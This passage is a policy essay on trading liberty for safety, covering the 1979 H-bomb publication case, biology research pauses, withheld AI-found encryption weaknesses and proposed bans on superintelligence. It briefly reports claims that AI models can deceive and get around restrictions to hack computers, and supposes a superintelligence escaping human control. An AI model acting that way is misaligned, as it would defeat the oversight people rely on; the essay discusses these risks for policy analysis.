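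A revised version of *The Holocaust Bomb* (Morland 1999) notes that twenty-four years later, the same five countries had acknowledged having hydrogen bombs. North Korea announced a test of one in 2017, but there is no sign that it learned how to build one from a magazine. This is strong evidence against the claim that publication would do direct and immediate harm. It is much weaker evidence on whether Warren was right to fear a small risk, because if the chance of disaster was one in 200,000, almost certainly nothing would have happened whichever way he ruled.

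The physicist Freeman Dyson first told Morland that millions of people would suffer because of the article. In a 1984 book he took this back, arguing that disclosure had made weapons design less glamorous to first-rate scientists, and that it was probably no coincidence that the number of countries with nuclear weapons had stopped growing at about the same time. Pakistan and North Korea have since tested bombs, which weakens the second point. Governments usually want nuclear weapons for reasons that have little to do with how glamorous they are to design.

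The case is better evidence of how courts handle secrecy disputes than of how dangerous it is to publish bomb designs. Warren's main mistake was factual, since he thought an order could still keep the design secret. The people best able to correct him had to argue behind closed doors. In April 1979 a scientist at the Livermore weapons laboratory sent Bethe documents that he believed bore "directly and importantly" on the case. His cover letter, posted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2002), stayed classified until 2001. According to MTSU, when the magazine asked Warren to lift the order, he classified his answer, and officials would not let the defendants read it.

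### Restrictions in biology

The Federation of American Scientists had told Warren that research on recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, might one day reveal means of destruction that ought not to be published. Biologists had already begun to restrict that research. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxins or genes from cancer viruses. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with safety measures matched to the risk, but not to do the most dangerous experiments for the time being. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, made similar rules binding on its grant holders.

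The pause seems to have held. Some scientists lost months of work, but few laboratories could do the experiments, and those asked to stop could see that they would soon resume. When the feared accidents did not happen, the authorities relaxed the rules.

Attempts to stop publication have gone less well. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Madison each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. In December a board that advises the American government on dangerous biology asked the journals Science and Nature to leave out the methods, but it had no power to compel them. Officials could not find a way to give the details only to people who needed them, such as those watching for dangerous mutations in wild birds. In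 March 2012, after seeing revised versions, the board reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government also made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could publish, and granted it.

Both papers appeared in full by June. Readers had waited about half a year, as they had for Morland's article. Flu researchers had also agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

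In October 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused federal funding for gain-of-function research, meaning work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous in mammals. The decision halted 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health later exempted ten, including work on MERS that scientists thought necessary for developing treatments, so the original rule had stopped some protective research by mistake. The pause applied to federal funding and did not bind private or foreign laboratories. In December 2017 the government replaced it with a system of review, and by 2019 officials had approved new work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka.

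President Trump went further on 5 May 2025 with an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government had a new policy, which was due within 120 days. The order also ended American funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. That summer the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of studies, some of them on tuberculosis, which kills over a million people a year. The September deadline passed without a new policy. Since the suspension lasts until there is one, officials could prolong it by doing nothing, whereas a sunset clause would end it unless they renewed it.

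In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists asked everyone not to build mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that they would be safe. The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same forms for their proteins and genes. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. It might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and few natural predators could digest it. The group thought such an organism was at least ten years away. Some members had been working towards mirror cells and stopped, giving up an ambitious scientific goal and a possible cheap way to manufacture mirror-image drugs.

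The call has no legal force, but nobody has announced making a mirror cell. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where research should stop, because some of them want to keep making large mirror molecules that could also be steps towards a mirror cell. The European Commission's ethics advisers have since listed the subject as an emerging issue in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research*.

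In these cases, restrictions worked best when they applied before anyone had made the discovery. Once a paper is ready to publish, its authors, their colleagues and the reviewers know what it contains, and all of them must stay silent to keep it secret. Stopping an experiment also usually restricts people less than banning publication in advance. A scientist who loses a grant can still complain publicly and explain what the research would have found.

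### What free inquiry is for

Free inquiry is an all-purpose good, because people with almost any aim do better if they can find out what is true. It also helps them survive. In January 2020 Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, let a colleague post the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus online without official permission. The authorities closed his laboratory the next day. Within days the American company Moderna had used the sequence to design a vaccine. If a government had suppressed the sequence to protect people, it would have left them in greater danger.

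Officials also make mistakes that only outsiders will expose. The Department of Energy had put a bomb report on a library shelf and had strong reasons to hide the mistake, whereas the magazine's supporters wanted to find it. If a government can forbid publication because it is dangerous, and can keep its evidence secret for the same reason, nobody outside the government can check whether the danger is real.

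People also need information to consent to risks. Morland argues that voters who know nothing of a policy can at best "periodically elect a wise dictator". Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a more informed say in 1976. Biologists had argued openly about recombinant DNA, so the city council heard that Harvard planned to build a laboratory for it and paused the riskier experiments. A panel of residents, mostly without training in the field, studied the question for several months and recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards, and the council agreed. The residents needed to know what the experiments were and what could go wrong, but not how to make a dangerous organism.

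These benefits depend on people having time to use what they learn. A criminal can use a published weakness in a lock the same evening, but everyone who owns that lock has to buy a new one. There is hardly any defence to discover against a hydrogen bomb. The case for publishing is strongest when defenders can act on the information quickly, as they could with the coronavirus sequence, and weakest when an attack is cheap and the defence would take years.

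One person who publishes also decides the matter for everyone else. Suppose that 20 laboratories have made the same discovery, that publishing it would be a disaster, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmless. The chance that at least one of them publishes is about 64 per cent, even though nearly all of them judge correctly. Bostrom and two colleagues at Oxford called this the unilateralist's curse. They suggested that someone in this position should give weight to others' decision to stay silent.

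Giving every laboratory a veto would create the reverse problem. If 20 laboratories each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly fearing a useful discovery, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one would block it. Zhang alone decided to release the sequence, and a single newspaper, the Press Connection, decided to print Hansen's letter. Zhang's decision probably saved many lives, and the newspaper's ended an order that no longer protected anything. A group that includes people with different interests and decides by majority is less likely to make either mistake, but it has to decide quickly and its members must be free to see the evidence.

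### Changing the order in which inventions arrive

Bostrom has also proposed differential technological development, a policy that relies less on silence. Governments, funders and scientists would try to slow inventions that make catastrophe more likely and speed up those that protect against it. They would not have to stop a dangerous invention forever, as long as the protection came first.

In the earlier example of a weapon that arrives before its antidote, faster research shortened the dangerous gap, but funders can also shorten it by delaying the weapon. If a deadly virus would otherwise arrive five years before a good defence, delaying the virus by two years and speeding up the defence by three would close the gap. Funders can do much of this with grants and prizes, without forbidding anyone to speak. The proposal on mirror life would similarly rule out mirror bacteria but allow work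 on small mirror-image molecules that could become medicines.

The same knowledge often serves both defence and attack. Fouchier and Kawaoka said that their work would help people recognise dangerous flu viruses in nature, but it also showed how to make one. If vaccine research brought the defence forward by three years but the virus forward by four, the time without a defence would grow from five years to six. Better masks and air filters are safer choices because it is hard to imagine how anyone could turn them into a weapon.

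Funders also have to guess correctly which inventions are dangerous. Many of the fears about recombinant DNA in 1974 turned out to be exaggerated, and the technique gave doctors human insulin and a safer hepatitis B vaccine. A long ban would have kept these from patients to prevent accidents that, as far as anyone knows, were never likely. Rivals may not slow down, either. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Slowing open research in other countries would not have stopped that, and might have left them less able to defend themselves.

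### The encryption discoveries of 2026

In late 2026 a similar dispute arose over the encryption that protects the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. They had told the American government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. On 2 December, government agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" but did not say which systems were affected (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

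Nobody suggests that broken encryption would end humanity, so the argument from necessity does not apply. The case for secrecy is that someone who learned the method might quickly begin reading private messages, while banks, hospitals and governments need years to replace their encryption. Federal agencies have until 2035 to finish, and Anthropic and OpenAI aim to move their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027. Foreign spies are also storing encrypted messages that they hope to read later, and no upgrade can protect a message they have already copied. Secrecy therefore protects people's privacy as well as their safety.

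Anthropic treated another result differently, publishing it on 30 November after showing it to the government and to outside cryptographers. The result was a new attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind many of the newer standards. Those experts judged that the attack did not threaten systems in use, so there was little reason to withhold it and good reason to let others test it. Anthropic and OpenAI say that encryption earns trust "by surviving repeated attempts to break" it.

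The National Security Agency wants to control what researchers look for as well as what they publish. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). The agency was also considering whether to require security clearances and a first look at important findings. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the government was right to make such decisions. But one of the sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it, much as the editors of The Progressive could not read a ruling in their own case.

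The agency is also an awkward referee because its job includes breaking codes, so it can gain from weaknesses that nobody repairs, although in this case it has urged people to replace the older encryption quickly. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) prefers that the civilian standards agency, NIST, speak for the government. He complains that experts must guess from hints in official guidance which systems are weak, and warns that frightened organisations may rush their upgrades and cause failures. He also doubts that the secret will last, telling Reuters that "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

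He may be right. According to Geo News, some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones, and the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. If so, foreign researchers could find the same weaknesses long before most organisations have upgraded. A pause in research would then mainly stop American companies from finding the next weakness first.

That is a better argument against the pause than against withholding the methods. Even a few months' delay is useful if people use it to replace the most important systems, but to do this sensibly they need to know which ones are weak. The government could name the affected systems without explaining how to attack them. This would give attackers a clue, though published guesses have already given them several. The government could also set a date for releasing the methods, after which officials would need a new reason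 to keep them secret.

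## What would preventing an AI catastrophe demand of other goods?

Some researchers want governments to ban anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. Programmers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and nobody can read those numbers and predict what the model will do in a new situation. Making AI reliably do what people intend is called alignment. Without it, a superintelligent system might pursue aims that conflict with human survival and be too capable for anyone to stop.

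*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. Of the researchers surveyed in 2023, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. These figures are judgements about something that has never happened. But a 10 per cent risk is ten times the risk in the earlier example of the open and closed policies, so even people who rejected the closed policy might accept large sacrifices to avoid it.

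### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced this bill in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office. The bill would permanently ban systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that only match human performance.

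The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. These include a system's ability to deceive people, to modify its own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

A separate, temporary pause would apply to systems whose training takes at least ten trillion trillion calculations (10^25). It would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. The department would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their lives and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the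 law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

The pause would end when a condition is met, with no fixed date. A Senate that refused to confirm the department's leaders could prolong it for years without voting to do so. A president who disliked it could hire quickly, issue weak rules and declare it over. By contrast, a 2025 Senate bill to evaluate models trained with more than 10^26 calculations would lapse after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The permanent ban on superintelligence would last until Congress repealed it, even if researchers solved alignment first.

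Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill but that it is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill would bind only the United States. It instructs the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic ban would not depend on reaching them.

### A draft agreement for the whole world

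Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think a ban in one country would achieve little. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their draft agreement would therefore have the United States and China lead a coalition that aims to include every country.

It would forbid new training runs above 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would require approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone could already download in 2025, took four or five times the proposed limit to train. People could keep using existing models.

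To enforce the limit, intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, electricity consumption, informants and surprise inspections to find the specialised chips that AI training needs. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person would come near that number. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to larger collections.

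Researchers keep finding ways to build more capable AI with the same amount of computation, so limits on chips would not be enough. The draft would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Even 50,000 would be about one person in 160,000, far fewer than would be monitored with the freedom tag. Like the biologists in this reference's first example, these researchers would bear most of the burden of a policy meant to protect everyone. Some would have to give up their vocation, and Fardell thinks other goods cannot replace a vocation.

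Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea". They cite as a precedent American limits on publishing nuclear research, the kind of rule the government used against The Progressive in 1979. A ban on AI research would also make it hard for outsiders to check the government's evidence. An engineer who thought the authorities had exaggerated the danger of a new training method might be unable to explain why without describing it. Unlike the 1979 case, the draft would try to stop the discovery, not just its publication, and in biology early restrictions of that kind have worked better.

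If a country built dangerous AI anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. States that refused to join would lose access to AI chips, so their citizens would miss out on some of AI's benefits because of an agreement their governments had rejected.

The agreement would end when AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Possible conditions for ending it include a record of solving alignment problems over many years, an expert consensus that the methods work, and a single development project under global monitoring. An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Most of humanity would have no vote for either government, so the people living under the restrictions would have little of the influence that Shue thought people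 need to make a guarantee reliable.

### Would the American bill outlaw AI that people already use?

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, argues that the bill would make leading AI models illegal. One of the six traits it forbids is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that had it. Yet when the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another forbidden trait.

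As evidence for the first claim, Schlangen cites METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

The sponsors could reply that companies might be able to keep their models after removing dangerous abilities under the department's supervision. That is plausible for hacking but much less so for deception, because a model that can write a detective novel or play poker well can also mislead someone. If the law covers every system that can deceive, it covers ordinary products that have nothing to do with extinction, and because it forbids possession, it also covers their users.

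The penalties make this vagueness worse because, as Schlangen points out, they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Someone could face prison for ignoring a risk that a system had one of the traits, even though experts disagree about what the traits are. Careful people would avoid anything a prosecutor might include, and so would give up legal research too.

Congress could solve much of this by limiting the bill to traits that a standard test can measure and exempting people who use a product they bought legally. But no test can show exactly how close a model is to superintelligence, so a broad definition would forbid many harmless systems, and a narrow one might not apply until the dangerous system already exists. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs even better AI. This would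 be a more precise target, although the original bill mentions the term only once and does not define it.

Anthropic has proposed a far narrower law. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. The casualty threshold is low, but the requirement of imminence is strict. A model with a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction ten years from now would cause 80 million deaths in expectation, yet a judge might have no power to block it. Like the law on derogation, this rule protects liberty well against exaggerated fears but does little about dangers that grow slowly. Anthropic also has an interest in a law that rarely blocks its products.

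The scientist Gary Marcus takes a middle position in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He supports creating an AI agency and might accept a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The case against acting alone is now stronger than when Scher and colleagues made their estimate. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that by early December the best downloadable model, from China, was about three months behind the best models that companies offer to the public. An American ban could require people to give up a great deal and delay the danger by only a few months, though it would be worth more if it helped persuade China to stop too.

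### Prohibition or resilience

Some critics reject prohibition. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades as people learned to use them. They expect people to remain in control of AI without drastic policies, and recommend resilience as the main protection against catastrophe. A resilient society has safeguards that help it absorb harm and recover, such as secure computer networks, spare hospital beds and more than one supplier of anything essential.

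Some argue that restricting access to AI concentrates power, whereas resilience does not. If only a few companies are allowed to build strong models, everyone else depends on those companies and on the officials who license them. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, goes further and thinks superintelligence would be safest if many people had it, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*.

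The rules around a complete ban on superintelligence would concentrate power, even though the ban itself would not give anyone more access than anyone else. The American bill would let the department decide which companies may build advanced AI. Under the draft agreement, two governments would control the largest collections of chips, and the single project that might eventually resume development would have no rival.

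Scher and colleagues accept that their plan could help authoritarian rulers, but they think continuing as now is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They can consistently hold this view and fear extinction, since a superintelligence might obey only its owners or nobody, and either would be disastrous. But their argument assumes that someone would otherwise build one. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody is about to, the agreement would concentrate power to prevent something that was not going to happen.

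Prohibitionists also reply that resilience cannot undo a loss of control. Engineers can restore a power station after a cyberattack because they are still alive and in charge, but nobody could repair anything after extinction. Scher and colleagues add that attackers may be ahead for a time even where defence eventually wins. For instance, AI might find weaknesses in essential computer systems faster than anyone could fix them. This is a sound objection to relying on resilience alone, but not a reason to neglect it, since resilience would help against most AI disasters short of extinction and takes away hardly any liberty.

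Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan returned to the question in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of it automating AI research, but they do not assume that this will end in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks where its answers can be checked and its abilities on open-ended tasks, and they expect changes in people and organisations to determine how quickly AI has its effects. They want to reform institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

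The chasm matters because taking control of the world would be an open-ended task. METR's figures are compatible with the chasm, since they concern well-specified tasks. But computers can check many results in AI research, so progress there might eventually produce systems that do well on open-ended tasks too. Nobody can yet rule this out, and the case for prohibition requires only a serious chance that it will happen.

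In the Time essay *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Scher and colleagues explain that waiting is risky because researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability, and once such a model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who might train another. If superintelligence is dangerous, an early ban could therefore restrict liberty less than a late one.

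The same reasoning would have supported a long and needless ban on recombinant DNA. People could also learn from testing AI in stages, as biologists did with their experiments, but nobody could learn from the mistake if superintelligence escaped human control.

### How far would the monitoring have to spread?

Prohibitionists say that inspecting a few large data centres intrudes on people much less than the surveillance of everyone that Bostrom's response to the vulnerable world hypothesis might require. This is true at first. The draft agreement would put no microphones in anyone's home. A person could keep 16 H100s without inspection, but at about half their top speed these would take roughly four years to reach the limit of 10^24 calculations. Anyone who wanted to break the limit quickly would need far more chips, which officials could look for.

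But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years the same 16 chips could produce in under two months a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 calculations today. After five or six years, a gaming computer with a sixth of the speed of one H100 could in principle do it within a year, although a large model would not fit in its memory. To keep preventing what the agreement prevents at the start, officials would eventually have to inspect people's homes. Scher and colleagues recognise this, doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

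The ban on research is meant to prevent that outcome. It would protect most people's privacy by restricting the research of a few thousand experts, and many people would think that a good trade if it worked. But a single discovery might upset the arrangement. The transformer, invented in 2017, is thought to have cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven. Another advance of that size would let the 16 permitted chips do in about seven months what now takes them four years. Governments would then have to extend the monitoring or accept more danger, and the draft allows them to change the thresholds after the agreement is in force.

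Models that people can download are harder still to control, since nobody can recall every copy. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it. DeepSeek-R1, for example, fits on 16 H100s, so the draft would let people run it without inspection. This is a problem only if such models are dangerous. They were about three months behind the leading models in December 2026 by Raschka's measure, and six or seven months behind in cybersecurity according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). A government that waited until a company's best model was clearly dangerous might have less than a year before anyone could download something similar.

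The American bill would face this problem immediately, because it forbids possessing a system with a precursor trait. If today's leading models have these traits, downloadable ones will soon have them too, if they do not already. Enforcing the law against everyone with a copy would mean searching private computers. Prosecutors would probably charge only companies, but then the other copies would remain. Officials would also have a law they could use against almost any programmer they disliked.

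Prohibition is less intrusive if governments act before dangerous models spread and the ban on research holds. If either condition fails, governments have to choose between ending the ban and monitoring far more people.

### AI as a tool of surveillance

AI also makes it cheaper to watch people, whether or not anyone is trying to prevent a catastrophe. Governments have long been able to record more than their officials could read. If 340 million Americans each spoke 15,000 words a day, a government with transcripts of all of them would need more than 42 million full-time readers, because a person reading 250 words a minute could cover only eight speakers in an eight-hour day. In 2025 a small AI model could read text for about ten cents per million tokens, which are the word fragments companies charge by. At that price, reading everything one person says in a year would cost less than a dollar,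 and doing the same for all Americans would cost about $250 million.

The figure leaves out microphones and transcription, and a small model would make many mistakes. The figure still shows that a government no longer needs a huge staff to search everyone's conversations. The Stasi relied on informers, any of whom might have warned a friend or refused to report one. A ruler who relies on software needs far fewer people to cooperate.

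A ban on superintelligence would do little to stop governments from surveilling their citizens, because existing AI can already read transcripts. Under the draft agreement, people would keep current models while governments gained control over the largest collections of chips, so a government would still have everything it needed for surveillance.

A dispute between Anthropic and the American military shows that the issue is already practical. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's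 argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August a California court had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The government has a reasonable point about control. A general needs to know that software will work in a war, and voters did not elect Anthropic to decide how their army fights. But if a private company should not set the limits on surveillance, Congress and the courts have to, especially when the government refuses to accept any restriction by contract.

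The government was defending its freedom to use a tool for national security, not trying to secure humanity's survival, and watching Americans would not obviously make extinction less likely. National security and human survival can even conflict. Roll Call quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which would give each country a reason to build it first. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, a country that wins that race endangers its own people along with everyone else. Politicians may still describe a national security measure as a measure for human survival, which is the danger critics of securitisation warn about.

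The dispute also affects how a ban should be written. A company that needs a government charter to stay in business would find it harder to refuse surveillance work, so a law meant to protect humanity from AI could make it easier for officials to use AI against their own citizens. To reduce that risk, Congress could require any licensing department it creates to consider only safety, and let companies appeal to a court when they suspect another motive.

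### What delay would cost

Casar hopes that AI will produce "medical breakthroughs", and says that the bill would not pause every system. Many medical uses could continue under the draft agreement too, since it makes exceptions for AI built for a particular purpose. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its makers a Nobel Prize, took fewer than 10^22 calculations to train. But Scher and colleagues admit that their ban might have to cover a broad range of AI research. General models also help scientists write programs, read papers and plan experiments, so some people would die of diseases that better AI would have helped to cure.

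About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would have prevented 1 per cent of these deaths, and a ban delayed this benefit by ten years, the ban would lead to 6 million deaths. Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points would save as many people now alive, in expectation. If AI would have prevented 10 per cent of deaths and the delay lasted thirty years, the ban would lead to 180 million deaths, and it would have to lower the chance of extinction by 2.25 percentage points to save as many people. These calculations leave out the people who would never be born after an extinction. They also ignore that most deaths prevented by medicine are of older people, while extinction would kill children too. Finally, they omit the other benefits a ban would delay, such as cheaper teaching for children whose schools are poor.

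Humanity could reverse a halt to AI development but not its own extinction, as prohibitionists sometimes point out. But the reversal would come too late for someone who died during the halt of a cancer that AI might have helped to cure. A halt can also prolong other dangers by delaying AI that might help to design a vaccine against an engineered virus, though it might equally delay AI that would help someone to make the virus.

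Estimates of the harm from delaying AI should rest on the same view of AI as estimates of its danger. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that people and organisations set the pace of change, then new drugs will still have to go through years of trials, and a ban would lead to fewer deaths in its first decade than enthusiasts expect. Someone who thinks superintelligence could cure most diseases within a few years is imagining a system powerful enough to be very dangerous if it escaped control, and so has more reason to worry about building it before anyone has solved alignment.

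## How much liberty may be given up for a given reduction in risk?

A restriction on liberty takes something from people for certain, but only lowers the probability that they will be harmed. Politicians usually call the choice between liberty and safety "balancing". Waldron argued in *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003) that people who use this word often do not say whose liberty they would give up, how they know the measure will work, or what justifies weighing a right against safety at all.

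### Whose liberty, and whose safety?

Sometimes the people who lose liberty are the ones who become safer. Waldron compares this to buying more potatoes and less meat when meat becomes expensive. Air passengers make this kind of exchange when they take off their shoes at a security gate. But he also describes a passenger who sees some Muslim men praying before a flight and makes a fuss until the airline removes them. The men lose their flight and gain nothing, while the passenger feels safer without giving anything up.

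Waldron explains why this matters with an argument from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. A person may choose to suffer at the dentist now to avoid worse pain later. Nozick argued that a society cannot justify hurting some of its members for the good of the whole in the same way, because it is made up of separate people, each with one life, and those who suffer may never get anything back.

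This problem can remain even when everyone shares the benefit. Suppose that imprisoning a biologist for ten years would lower everyone's chance of dying in an epidemic by one in a million. Among eight billion people, this would save 8,000 lives on average. The biologist would become safer too, but someone with forty years left to live would gain only about twenty minutes of life on average.

Pintore (2010), in *Tortura, sicurezza e argomenti*, takes this objection seriously but doubts that the worst security measures are wrong because their burdens are unequal. Detention without trial would still be unjust if officials chose the detainees at random from the whole population. A law that affects only one group can be fair if the reason for it would apply to anyone who posed the same danger. For example, a rule about storing smallpox restricts only a few virologists, but it would restrict anyone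 else who kept the virus. An unequal burden is therefore not always a reason to reject a policy, though it may be a reason to compensate the people who bear it, such as scientists whose work a government stops.

### Proof that a measure works

According to Pintore, Waldron thinks governments often adopt security measures mainly to show that they are doing something. He would sacrifice a right only if it were certain, or at least clearly probable, that people would become safer as a result. David Cole and Jules Lobel went further in *Less Safe, Less Free*. According to Waldron's review in The New York Review of Books, they considered the exchange of liberty for security after 2001 a fraud as well as an injustice.

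Pintore replies that nobody could meet Waldron's standard of proof. Governments require buildings to withstand earthquakes, and forbid people to shout "fire" in a crowded theatre, without knowing the exact probabilities. She adds that calming a panic can be a real benefit, since fear itself does harm.

Waldron's standard would be especially hard to meet for extinction, because there are no past cases to study. But a government can still test parts of a policy. It can send inspectors to look for materials that colleagues have hidden, or order a harmless piece of DNA that a supplier's software ought to flag. The American phone records programme ran for years before an independent board found that it had contributed very little. A government that wants to restrict liberty should at least have to run tests like these first and publish the results, unless publishing them would help an attacker.

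### Are rights the kind of thing to balance?

Waldron's deepest objection to balancing is that rights exist to limit what a majority may take from a minority, so a government that weighs them against security has already ignored their purpose. He says that balancing has a "treacherous logic" because people accept it in easy cases, such as removing their shoes at the airport, and officials then use it to justify mass detention and abusive interrogation.

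Pintore thinks it is a mistake to treat those cases alike. Fingerprinting someone and imprisoning them without trial affect very different parts of their freedom, and someone can accept the first and reject the second. She also points out that lawmakers must weigh interests against each other even to decide where a right ends. Freedom of speech, for instance, has never included the freedom to publish other people's medical records.

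Mendus (2012), in *Professor Waldron Goes to Washington*, criticises Waldron's view that torture is wrong in every possible case. She shares his disgust at how few people objected to torture after 2001, but argues that one can condemn what happened then without ruling torture out in all circumstances. She thinks such absolute rules are poor moral advice for governments. Yet the frightened officials whom Waldron worries about are the least able to judge whether their case is exceptional. That is a good reason never to trade away a few rights, but it does not apply to every licence or inspection that a safety policy might require.

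### Posner and Vermeule on trade-offs and deference

The best-known defence of balancing is *Terror in the Balance* (2007), by the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule. They argue that in an emergency the government should be free to adjust liberties by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and that judges should not second-guess it.

Their argument uses an idea from economics. Each possible policy can be plotted on a graph by how much security and how much liberty it provides. Some policies are wasteful, because another would provide more of both. The rest form a frontier, along which people can have more security only by accepting less liberty. When an attack reveals a new danger, security becomes more valuable, so a sensible government moves along the frontier towards security.

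Macdonald (2009), in *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy*, disputes their assumption that advanced democracies are usually on this frontier already. In 2004, officials did not inspect 95 per cent of the as many as nine million shipping containers that entered the United States. Inspecting more would have cost money but hardly reduced liberty. Britain made the opposite mistake when it allowed ministers to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely but not British ones. The judges who ruled against this in 2004 reasoned that if the country could cope with dangerous Britons without locking them up, it could do the same with foreigners.

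Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, replies that the theory always allowed for policies below the frontier, where security and liberty can both increase. This is a fair answer, but it makes the theory much less useful to a government that wants to restrict liberty. The government would first have to show that it had run out of ways to make people safer without restricting them. Hardly any government could show this for engineered viruses, since most could still buy better air filters for public buildings or store more vaccine.

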